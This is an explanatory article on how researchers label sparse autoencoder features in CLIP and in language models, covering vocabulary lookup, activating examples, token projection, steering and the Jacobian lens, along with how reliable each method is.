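# Naming the learned features of neural networks: vocabulary lookup, activating examples and scored explanations

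## What a feature is and what its label claims

Feature labeling is the task of describing in words what the internal units of a neural network represent. It is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Anyone with access to the network can read these numbers, but it isn't clear what they mean. Since about 2023, a common approach has been to break each list into a small set of learned parts, called features, and give each feature a short description, called a label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "legal citations". Researchers who study a model or check it for unsafe behavior then work largely from the labels, so their conclusions depend on how accurate the labels are.

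### Why neurons are hard to name

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called the activation vector, usually written x. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, x has 4,096 entries. One can picture x as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and most methods for naming features compare directions in that space.

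A neuron is a single position in one of these lists. Many neurons are hard to name because they have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Neurons with a single meaning can occur in the same layer as polysemantic ones, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field.

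The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more at nearly right angles. Because most concepts are absent from most inputs, a network can give each of a great many concepts its own nearly perpendicular direction, with some interference when several occur together. Each concept is then spread over many neurons, which also help represent many other concepts.

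Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to more than one pattern. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on-off neuron and four equally common patterns, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the average prediction error (the cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the error is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces the error, so it favors the neuron that fires on both, even though nothing is in superposition. This was one reason they stopped trying to build networks whose neurons each respond to one pattern, and instead split up the activations of a trained network.

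### The sparse autoencoder

The tool they used for the splitting was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the same tool at about the same time. An SAE consists of two equations:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each feature. The SAE multiplies that row with x entry by entry, sums the products and adds the feature's bias from b_enc. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero, which gives the feature's activation. The activation is zero when the feature is off, and larger the further x extends along the row. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column for each feature, called its decoder direction. The SAE multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation,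 then adds the results and a final bias to get x̂, an approximation of x. The SAE thus approximates a dense list of numbers with a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

The Qwen Team (2026) released SAEs for Qwen3-8B in *Qwen-Scope* that turn the 4,096 numbers of x into about 64,000 features and keep only the 50 or 100 strongest for each token. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), trained on Google's Gemma 3 models, instead zero out every activation below a learned threshold. Both methods refine the plain ReLU. *Gemma Scope 2* also calls the learned unit a "latent" and reserves "feature" for the concept that the model itself supposedly represents. The distinction is sound because a learned unit may not match any such concept, but much of the literature uses "feature" for both.

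Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss as small as possible. In the version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the loss for one vector is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

where f_i is the activation of feature i and d_i its decoder direction. The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to x, the sum makes activity costly so that few features are on at once, and λ sets the balance. Nothing in the formula has to do with meaning. Training therefore ends with a numbered list of features and no names. The reconstruction is also imperfect: the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, so a sizable remainder may belong to no feature at all. Even a perfect set of labels would leave that part undescribed.

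### Input side and output side

A feature's encoder row determines when it is active, and its decoder direction determines how it affects later layers. The decoder direction is the vector that the feature contributes to the reconstruction, so later layers compute with it whenever someone puts the reconstruction back into the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore treat a feature as a pair of vectors. Researchers observe a feature's effect on the model's output by steering, which means raising or lowering the activation by hand and looking at how the text changes.

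The inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it promotes can be about different things. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and that makes the model more likely to write about war. The two topics are related (trade wars, bidding wars), but it would be hard to guess either one from the other. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives two clearer examples from Gemma 2. One feature is strongly active on the word "primary" but has almost no useful effect on the output; at high strength it makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature produces fluent sentences about hair when its strength is increased, although "hair" is not among the tokens that activate it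 most. In the paper's sample, features from the first half of the network mostly had recognizable inputs and little direct effect on the output, while features from the last third showed the opposite pattern.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 215 features of Gemma 2 that had well-supported descriptions of both what activates them and what they promote. For 70.7% of these features, the two descriptions did not express the same concept. That figure needs some care, because the study started from 250 features and dropped those without two good descriptions, and a language model helped with the sorting. Most of the mismatches are fairly mild. For example, a feature that is active on tourism promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu, and a single loose label might cover both. Only 7% of the features had no discernible link between the two descriptions, like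 the one that is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". Bricken and colleagues had hoped in 2023 that a feature's effects would be consistent with its inputs, but for most of these features that holds only loosely.

The mismatch can occur even when the encoder row and the decoder direction point in similar directions. Liu and Deng found them closely aligned in the SAEs for Gemma 2, the same model family. Presumably the later layers account for much of the change from tourism to Malibu.

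### Three claims in one label

Suppose that a feature has the label "hospitals". This looks like one statement, but a reader can take it as any of three:

- an activation claim, that the feature is active on inputs about hospitals and inactive on the rest;
- an effect claim, that raising the feature moves the output toward hospitals and lowering it moves the output away;
- an identity claim, that this is the hospital feature, as against all the others in the dictionary.

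A label can be true as one kind of claim and false as another. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of the 10,000 texts in a test set. The set has 120 texts about hospitals, and the feature is active on 90 of them. The label "hospitals" is then roughly true as an activation claim. But if a researcher turns the feature up and the model begins to write about lawsuits and compensation, the label is false as an effect claim. And if three other features in the dictionary are also active on hospital texts, the label doesn't distinguish this feature from them.

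Tests of such claims use a few standard measures. Precision is the share of the texts a label describes that activate the feature, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of the activating texts that the label describes, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The two figures swap if a paper treats the feature as a detector for the concept instead of treating the label as a prediction about the feature. Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two series of numbers rise and fall together, such as a feature's real activations and those predicted from its label. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their length. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

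Templeton and colleagues set out to establish two things for each feature they discussed at length: that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, which they call specificity, and that intervening on the feature produces the relevant behavior. Specificity is only half of the activation claim, since a feature can be specific to hospitals and still miss most texts about them. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a stricter working definition, under which a feature must reliably respond to the concept in the input and also change that concept's role in the output when someone manipulates it. They looked at a feature of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, whose automatically written label was "references to coffee". It is active on "coffee shop" and also on "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral,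 the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". So the input side and the output side of this feature agree with each other perfectly well, and the label is too narrow for both. (A good guess at a better one would be "words that begin with coff".)

The identity claim gets less attention than the other two and is the hardest to define. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, point out that "the same feature" may mean the same direction, the same activations, the same effect on the output or the same explanation. They prove that the first two are independent, even in SAEs that reconstruct x exactly. Two features can have identical decoder directions but never be active together, or perpendicular directions but exactly proportional activations. A high cosine similarity between two decoder directions therefore doesn't prove that one label fits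 both features.

Another problem is that the SAE can split a concept among several features, sometimes sensibly and sometimes arbitrarily. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how two features could divide mathematical terms between them with no discernible principle. Each looks clean by itself and might well be labelled "mathematics". Only comparing the two would show that neither covers the whole concept.

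### Audits, and why machines write the labels

An audit is an investigation of a model for hidden, biased or unsafe behavior. Auditors can use labels to decide where to look. They may search the labels for a word such as "deception", or take a bad response, rank the features by how active they were on it and read the labels of the strongest. The Qwen Team used the second method on a model that had slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. Near the top of the ranking they found a Chinese-language feature, number 6159, and when they suppressed it the model stopped mixing languages. The ranking supported only the activation claim, while the suppression supported the effect claim as well. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warn that a model can represent the idea of a lie without telling one, for example when it processes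 a story about lying. Even an accurate label therefore doesn't show that the model is lying.

An audit of this kind needs labels for the whole dictionary, because nobody knows beforehand which features will matter. Kim and colleagues put the typical size of an SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features. McDougall and colleagues went up to about a million for selected layers, and Templeton and colleagues up to 34 million, although about 65% of those never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Each of these counts is for one SAE at one place in the network. The Qwen Team trained SAEs for all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, and got more than two million features in total. A person who spent five minutes on each feature would need some 34 working weeks for a dictionary of 16,384, and five minutes is a short time to check all three claims. According to Kim and colleagues, studies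 that inspect features by hand usually stop at around a hundred. A program has to label the rest, and often another program has to judge the labels, with no known correct answers to check either program against.

Most feature labels come from one of three methods. Vocabulary lookup picks the words or tokens from a fixed list that lie closest to the feature's direction. It compares them either in a space that images and text share or, inside a language model, through the matrix that turns activations into next-token scores. Labeling from activating examples collects the inputs that activate the feature most, and a person or a language model describes what they have in common. Scored explanation has a language model write a description and then tests it, for instance by having a model predict the feature's activations from the description alone. The tokens that a feature promotes are evidence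 about its effect, whereas activating examples are evidence about its inputs. In their basic form, none of the three methods compares the feature with its neighbors in the dictionary, so the identity claim usually goes untested.

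## Matching features to words in an image-text space

Vocabulary lookup is easiest to follow in a model that represents images and text in the same space. The best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP (2021), has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a single vector, called an embedding, and both encoders produce embeddings of the same length (512, 768 or 1,024 numbers, depending on the version). OpenAI trained the encoders together on images from the web and their captions. Each training step compares every image in a batch with every caption, and adjusts the encoders so that an image has a higher cosine similarity with its own caption than with the others. A photo of a bridge therefore has a higher cosine similarity with the word "bridge" than with the word "spoon". If an SAE finds a feature in the image embeddings, the feature's decoder direction lies in the same space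 as the word embeddings, so one can look for the word whose embedding points the same way.

### From a feature to the nearest word

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, turned this idea into a procedure with three steps:

1. They trained an SAE on CLIP's embeddings of the images in CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web. The SAE had 8,192 features, eight times the 1,024 numbers in the embedding. Its training used no captions or other labels.
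2. They put the 20,000 most frequent English words through the text encoder, which gave one embedding for each word.
3. For each feature, they computed the cosine between its decoder direction and every word embedding. The word with the highest cosine became the label.

In symbols, with d_i for the decoder direction, V for the word list and T for the text encoder:

label of feature i = arg max over v in V of cos(d_i, T(v))

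(The formula in the paper has "arg min", which would pick the least similar word. That is a misprint, since the text describes the closest word.)

If no other feature were active, the reconstructed embedding would point exactly along d_i, so the label is the word that CLIP would match best to an image containing only this concept. Labeling the whole dictionary requires about 164 million cosines, which can be computed quickly in a single matrix multiplication. But once the SAE exists, the lookup uses no images, so it doesn't check which images activate the feature, and the activation claim needs a separate test.

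A feature's label depends on the word list. Suppose, in two dimensions, that a feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the list has two words, "bridge" at (1, 0) and "arch" at (0, 1). The cosines are 0.80 and 0.60, so the label is "bridge". If "arch bridge" is then added at (0.71, 0.71), its cosine with the feature is 0.99, so it becomes the label even though the feature hasn't changed. Rao and colleagues saw similar changes in CLIP when they added or removed words.

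In 2023, Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng published CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that uses CLIP to name single neurons in vision networks. It runs a set of images through the network and records how active the neuron is on each one. CLIP then scores the same images against every word on a list, and the neuron gets the word whose scores best match its activations. If a neuron is active on two photos of bridges but not on photos of a dog or a cake, "bridge" is a good match because CLIP also gives it high scores on the two bridge photos. CLIP-Dissect therefore gives direct evidence about the activation claim, which Discover-then-Name leaves open. But it depends on the choice of images, and it can't properly match a concept that none of them shows.

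### A survey and a test on labeled scenes

Rao and colleagues checked some of their labels with a small survey. They sorted the 8,192 features by the cosine similarity between feature and label, then drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle and five from the bottom 2,000. For comparison, they added nine neurons from CLIP's own embedding, labeled with CLIP-Dissect. Each question showed a unit's label and twelve images, the four that activated the unit most in each of three datasets. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the images shared a recognizable concept and, if so, whether the label described it. The researchers circulated the survey internally and received 22 responses.

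Features with higher cosines were rated more consistent. In the lowest group, some features had no common concept to label. The SAE features also did better overall than the neurons on both questions. A few features were consistent but had the wrong name, which Rao and colleagues attribute partly to the list containing only single words. With five features per group, the survey is reasonable evidence for the order of the groups, but not for how many of the 8,192 labels are right. It also showed only the images that activated each feature most strongly, so a highly rated label could still be wrong for weaker activations.

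Their other test used SUN Attributes, a set of scene photos labeled for 102 attributes, and took those attributes as the word list. Rao and colleagues dropped the features that matched no attribute well, merged those that matched the same attribute, and used held-out images to set a cutoff for each attribute. They then compared the attributes predicted for each photo with the true ones by the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes on both lists divided by the number on either. If a photo has ten true attributes and the method predicts ten, three of them correctly, the index is 3 out of 17, or about 18%.

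The named features scored 18.3%. Comparing each image embedding directly with the attribute words, without an SAE, scored 22.0%, and an earlier method had reached 15.7% under similar conditions. Using named features therefore lowers the score somewhat, but most of the errors seem to come from CLIP or from the attribute labels. The test is also weak evidence about the quality of labels from the full list, because choosing among 102 attributes that suit the photos is much easier than choosing among 20,000 words.

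Rao and colleagues then trained image classifiers on the named features. On ImageNet, a standard set of images in 1,000 classes, their classifier was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for one trained on the raw embeddings. This shows that the features keep most of the useful information, but it isn't evidence that the names are accurate, because shuffling the names would not change the classifier's accuracy.

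### Discarding weak matches

If names get worse as the cosine falls, the weak ones can be discarded. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a new design, the Matryoshka SAE. During training it reconstructs each embedding several times, first from a few of the strongest features and then from more and more, so that it learns both coarse and fine concepts. They named the features as Rao and colleagues did, but used frequent words from web captions as the word list. They kept only the best word for each feature, and only if its cosine was above 0.42 and more than twice that of the second-best word. One name that passed was "smile", with a cosine of 0.59. The images and captions that activate this feature most are nearly all about smiling.

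They counted the names that passed all three checks in dictionaries of three sizes:

| Type of SAE | 6,144 features | 12,288 features | 24,576 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU, strongest sparsity penalty | 97 | 31 | 16 |
| 64 strongest features kept | 238 | 232 | 238 |
| Matryoshka, more weight on coarse levels | 140 | 132 | 121 |

For the Matryoshka SAE, 140 names is about 2% of the smallest dictionary, and 121 is 0.5% of the largest. Making the dictionary four times as large did not increase the number of names that passed. The remaining features may still be meaningful, because the second check is very strict. It rejects a feature whenever the list has two good words for it, and this list contained "blue", "blau" and "bleu". In the two-dimensional example, "arch bridge" at 0.99 would fail because "bridge" is at 0.80. A better vocabulary can therefore lower the number of names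 that pass. Zaigrajew and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the low counts, for much the same reason.

The cutoff of 0.42 doesn't carry over to other SAEs either. An SAE of this kind subtracts a learned bias from every input, so it would seem consistent to subtract it from the word embeddings too. When Zaigrajew and colleagues tried this, the cosines of features with good names fell from around 0.5 to around 0.2. More than 95% of the words still had the same best-matching feature, so the order of the matches seems much more stable than the size of the cosines. The researchers decided not to subtract the bias, which is defensible, but it means that the cutoff depends on a preprocessing choice.

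### The gap between images and words

A further difficulty is that CLIP's image and text embeddings form two separate cones in their shared space. Liang and colleagues described this separation, known as the modality gap, in 2022. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) measured cosines in COCO, a large set of photos with captions. Two photos usually had a clearly positive cosine, and so did two captions, but the cosines between photos and captions were closer to zero.

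Giving every word in the example a third coordinate of 2, which the feature lacks, shows how the gap affects a lookup. "Bridge" moves to (1, 0, 2) and "arch bridge" to (0.71, 0.71, 2), and their cosines with the feature drop from 0.80 to 0.36 and from 0.99 to 0.44. "Arch bridge" is still the best match, but a cutoff of 0.5 would now discard it. Bhalla and colleagues correct for the gap by subtracting the average image embedding from every image and the average word embedding from every word, then scaling the results back to length one. Without the correction, their method did worse on all three measures they tried. The formula in Discover-then-Name doesn't include this correction.

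Subtracting an average can't help if a feature has no real counterpart in text. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, looked for such cases among the individual positions of CLIP's embedding. They ran about 10,000 images and their captions through a version of CLIP, and for each position computed the average of

|image value| / (|image value| + |text value|)

The result is near 1 if a position responds mostly to images and near 0 if it responds mostly to text. One image-dominated position responded most strongly to pictures with repeated patterns, and the matching captions were much less uniform. Another responded to blue, watery scenes, but its captions were about snow and winter. A text-dominated position had captions about couples hugging, while its images mostly had the color red in common.

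The examples are more convincing than the counts. Yan and colleagues say that most positions serve both images and text, but their table lists only 44 such positions, against 426 for images and 554 for text. Deleting the image-dominated positions lowered image-classification accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% after deleting the same number at random. The effect is in the expected direction but small. There is some stronger evidence for SAE features, but it is secondhand. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse CLIP* that Papadimitriou and colleagues found in 2025 that most features of SAEs trained on CLIP's shared space were active only on images or only on text.

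The lookup gives every feature a word. A feature for a particular visual texture, for example, would get the closest word even if no word ever activates it.

### Putting the words in earlier

One way to avoid the problem is to start with the words. The SpLiCE method of Bhalla and colleagues doesn't learn any features, and uses the vocabulary itself as the dictionary. They took the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of web captions, after removing near-duplicates. For an image embedding z, and a matrix C whose columns are the word embeddings, SpLiCE looks for weights w that minimize

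‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ w_j, with no w_j below zero

This is nearly the same as the loss of an SAE, except that the dictionary is fixed in advance. The result is a weighted list of typically 5 to 20 words, so no separate naming step is needed. The method assumes that the embedding of a mixture is roughly a sum of the embeddings of its parts. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. The best weights for the two separate embeddings were close to one half each, and the weighted sum of the embeddings had a cosine of about 0.76 with the embedding of the combined image, so the assumption holds approximately.

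SpLiCE can be useful for examining a set of images. In CIFAR100, a common dataset of small images, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts in the class "woman", and at least 70 of the class's 600 images showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. But SpLiCE can only use the words in its list. It describes curly-coated retrievers, a breed of dog, as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". This describes the breed fairly well but doesn't show whether CLIP has a separate direction for it. The rebuilt embeddings were also often no closer to the originals, by cosine, than those from a dictionary of random directions, even though they worked nearly as well as the originals for classification. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly meaningless noise. Missing words probably play a role too, since accuracy on ImageNet rose considerably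 when they added the names of its classes to the list.

Qin and colleagues instead changed CLIP. They widened its output to 55,296 numbers, set all negative values to zero, and trained it from scratch in the usual way. Fewer than 1% of the outputs are active for a given input, so they behave much like SAE features. Most respond to both images and text, presumably because the training rewards agreement between the two, so no cosine lookup is needed to name them. Qin and colleagues fed in 98,619 words and named each feature with the words that activated it most.

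A name of this kind is based on the words that activate the feature, and one can check it against the images that activate it. Qin and colleagues report that the words and images agree well for most features, although their evidence is largely a set of examples. There are features for dogs, cats and David Beckham. The one they call "British" is active on pictures of British money, buildings and food, but the words that activate it most are mainly names of cities, so a program that took the top word would give it too narrow a label. The main limitation is that the names describe this new model and don't transfer to the versions of CLIP that people already use.

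Names can also go out of date during training. One of these features changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" and then to "David Beckham". Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that small changes in an ordinary SAE's sparsity, dictionary size or random starting values can produce very different features with similar reconstruction errors. An SAE's features therefore need to be named again after retraining.

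### Features that correct other features

The nearest word is sometimes badly wrong because the decoder direction is only part of the concept. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *CFM* with a Matryoshka SAE. In this kind of SAE, the first features have to reconstruct the embedding by themselves and later ones add what is still missing, so the direction of a late feature is a correction to a more general one. The nearest word to their feature for baked potatoes was "Inspiron", a line of laptops.

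In the two-dimensional example, a general feature would supply (1, 0) for bridges, and a finer one would add (0, 1) when the bridge has arches. The finer feature's direction alone matches "arch" perfectly, even though the feature is active only on arch bridges. Adding the two directions gives (1, 1), which matches "arch bridge". Wittenmayer and colleagues name features in essentially this way. Their SAE works on 196 small patches of each image. They count feature A as a parent of feature B if A is active on at least 75% of the patches where B is active, giving more weight to patches where B is strong. To name B, they add to its direction the SAE's output bias and the directions of its parents, weighted by how active the parents are on B's strongest patches. They then look up the word nearest to the total, which gives the potato feature a sensible name.

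The names now depend on finding the right parents. Wittenmayer and colleagues gave a language model images for 1,000 parent-child pairs. Its answers indicated a clear direction for only 376 pairs and matched the assigned parent in 300 of those.

CFM also changes how words enter the text encoder. The usual practice is to put each word into a template such as "a photo of a …". CLIP's text encoder is sensitive to grammar, so this template favors nouns, and a feature for an action or a surface may be named after an object. CFM instead uses ten templates for nouns, ten for verbs and ten for adjectives. It averages each word's embeddings within each set and scores the word by the highest of its three cosine similarities with the feature.

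To compare methods, Wittenmayer and colleagues took the labels of the ten strongest features for each of a set of COCO photos and asked GPT-5 mini whether each label was present in the photo. Labels for common objects would often match by chance, so they also measured the rate for labels drawn at random from the same method. CFM's rate was 42.8 percentage points above its random rate, compared with 26.2 for the Matryoshka SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues and 20.4 for Discover-then-Name. CFM probably gives better names, but the test can't show how much of the gain comes from the parents or the templates, because CFM also has a larger vocabulary, a different SAE and features for patches instead of whole images.

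### Reading a low cosine

When even the best word has a low cosine, no word on the list points in nearly the same direction as the feature, given the templates and the preprocessing. In the survey by Rao and colleagues, such features were also less likely to have a recognizable concept, so a low cosine is a good reason to distrust the label. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss the feature, because the list may lack the right word, the feature may correct another feature, it may respond to something visual that captions rarely mention, or the modality gap may have lowered all the cosines.

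What counts as a low cosine depends on the setup. In 1,024 dimensions, the best of 20,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.13 with a given feature, so a label with a cosine of 0.15 is hardly better than chance. Word embeddings aren't random directions, so it would be safer to compare against the same lookup run on random vectors. It also helps to read the next few words on the list. If the best matches are all dog breeds with similar cosines, the feature may well stand for dogs in general, as Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest.

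A high cosine also has limits, because it concerns only what the feature adds to the embedding. Rao and colleagues show a feature labeled "plane" that is active on a picture of an airport terminal, and they attribute such cases to associations that CLIP learned in training. To find them, one has to look at the images that activate the feature.

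## Reading a language feature from the tokens it promotes

Vocabulary lookup needs no second encoder in a language model, because the model already has a vocabulary. The model's last step turns an activation vector into a score for every token in that vocabulary, and a researcher can apply the same step to a feature's decoder direction. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the feature promotes most directly.

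### From a direction to a list of tokens

Each layer of a language model reads the activation vector and adds its own result to it. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (LayerNorm) and multiplies it by the output matrix W_U (the unembedding matrix), which has one row for each token. The dot product of the vector with a row, as in an SAE's encoder, gives that token's score, or logit. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them.

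Because each layer adds to the vector, a feature's contribution at one layer stays in the sum until the end, unless later layers cancel it. Token projection therefore skips the later layers and applies the last step to the feature alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write it as

w = W_U LayerNorm(v_f)

where v_f is the decoder direction of feature f and w is the list of token scores. The idea comes from the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020. The logit lens applies the same step to whole activation vectors from intermediate layers.

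Suppose that a feature has the direction (0.7, 0.1). In many recent models the rescaling mostly amounts to dividing by the root mean square of the entries, here 0.5, which gives (1.4, 0.2). With a vocabulary of five tokens, the scores could be as follows:

| Token | Row of W_U | Score |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (2, 1) | 3.0 |
| clinic | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 |
| the | (0, 1) | 0.2 |
| court | (−1, 2) | −1.0 |
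| lawsuit | (−2, 1) | −2.6 |

For "nurse", the calculation is 2 × 1.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.0. A person might label this feature "medical care". The bottom of the list can help too, and here it shows that the feature lowers legal words relative to the rest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write each feature's description from its 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.

The scores in the last column differ from the amounts by which the logits would rise, because the model rescales the whole activation vector, to which many features contribute, whereas the projection rescales one feature by itself. Liu and Deng acknowledge that readers may question this choice. The order of the tokens is more useful than the size of the scores.

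Projection takes very little compute. The output matrix of Mistral AI's Ministral 3 8B has 131,072 rows, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would need about 2.1 billion scores. A single matrix multiplication produces all of them, without running the model on any text. Projection also works for features that never activate in a sample and so have no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions to find inputs that activated some features of Gemma 2 that had seemed dead.

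This method assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer, but W_U fits the vectors that leave the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same concept along a different direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) applies the logit lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt that requires the model to think of the planet Mars and then its color. The logit lens gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below about 58% of the model's depth. A feature's projection uses the same matrix, so it also becomes less reliable in early layers.

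### Turning the feature up

TokenChange, the second method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, runs the model instead of skipping the later layers:

1. They run 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each and record the logits at every position.
2. They fix the feature's activation at a chosen high value and run the same prompts again.
3. For each token in the vocabulary, they average the change in its logit over all positions and prompts. The 20 tokens at the top of this ranking and the 20 at the bottom go to the explainer.

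This is a causal test because the two runs differ only in the feature's activation, so any consistent change in the logits is an effect of the feature, including its effects through later layers. Projection involves no intervention, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "correlative". It may be more accurate to call it a prediction of the feature's direct effect, which the rest of the model can strengthen or overturn.

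In the toy case, suppose the later layers respond to (1.4, 0.2) by adding (−2.4, 0.3), perhaps because the model has learned to connect hospitals with malpractice. The vector that reaches W_U is then (−1.0, 0.5). "Lawsuit" now scores 2.5 and "court" 2.0, while "nurse" drops to −1.5. TokenChange would put the legal words first, but a projection would still give "nurse" and "clinic".

TokenChange needs 32 short runs for each feature, or about 524,000 for a dictionary of 16,384 features, plus one set of ordinary runs that all features can share. It also forces the feature on in texts where it would normally be off. The business feature that promotes "war", for example, may do so mainly through phrases such as "trade war", which would fit in few places in random prompts. Setting the feature's strength too low has no visible effect, and setting it too high ruins the text. In tests by Gur-Arieh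 and colleagues, both methods generally described a feature's effect better than activating examples did, but described the inputs that activate it less well.

### The Jacobian lens

Another remedy is to work out once, for a whole layer, what the later layers usually do to a vector. Gurnee and colleagues do this with a Jacobian, which is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes when someone slightly changes one number in an intermediate vector. They compute such tables for 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each and average them:

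J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and position t. Since t′ can be any later position, the average covers words that the model might produce further on as well as the next one. The lens then reads a vector with

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's final rescaling. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, the formula becomes the logit lens. In the toy case, a J with the rows (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.4) turns (1.4, 0.2) into (−1.0, 0.5), so the lens ranks "lawsuit" first. One matrix would serve for every feature at that layer.

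The Jacobian lens is a compromise between projection and TokenChange. It accounts for the later layers, but only through a linear approximation that is accurate for small changes and averaged over many contexts. The averaging mostly hides an effect that is strong in a few contexts and absent in the rest. Steering is still the better test for a single feature that matters to an audit.

Most of the evidence for the Jacobian lens concerns activation vectors. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all six sets of prompts with a known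 hidden step, the Jacobian lens recovered that step more reliably than the logit lens, although the difference was modest in two. It also did better than the tuned lens, an earlier method that trains a map for each layer to match the model's final output. The tuned lens tends to give the final answer too early and miss the steps before it.

These results make a fairly strong case for the middle layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens, too, gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to detect it. They also can't make sense of some readings in the later layers. The basic version of the lens has no separate direction for a concept that takes several tokens.

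### How many features have a readable token list

As with the word lookup in CLIP, every direction gets a list, so researchers need a way to tell which lists mean anything.

Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to SAE features to sort them, not to label them. They passed the decoder directions of about a million features from one layer through it and calculated the kurtosis of each feature's token scores. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. A feature with the automatically written label "numeric constraints and ranges" had a kurtosis of 20.9, higher than about 99.9% of features. Its top tokens included "limits", "Limit" and the Spanish or Portuguese fragment "lím", and it was active on phrases such as "strictly positive". A feature for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation had a kurtosis of only 0.5, and its top tokens were unrelated to page numbers.

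Features that simply produce the next word also have a sharp peak, so a peak doesn't prove that a feature represents an abstract concept. Gurnee and colleagues identified these features by checking whether the next word in the text was often among the feature's top ten tokens. Without them, at most about 15% of the features in any layer passed the cutoff, so the Jacobian lens gives no clear name for most of the dictionary. The low-scoring features in their examples have recognizable functions, such as tracking the loop variable in a piece of code, but these functions involve syntax and bookkeeping, which single tokens describe poorly.

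Liu and Deng did a similar count with plain projection. They called a feature semantic if its token list passed three checks: the top ten tokens had similar spellings, their embeddings had high cosine similarity, and the scores of the top 100 were concentrated on a few tokens. One passing feature in Gemma 2 had "freezer", "ice" and "chilled" among its top tokens, and another had forms of "your" in several languages. Averaged over the layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B.

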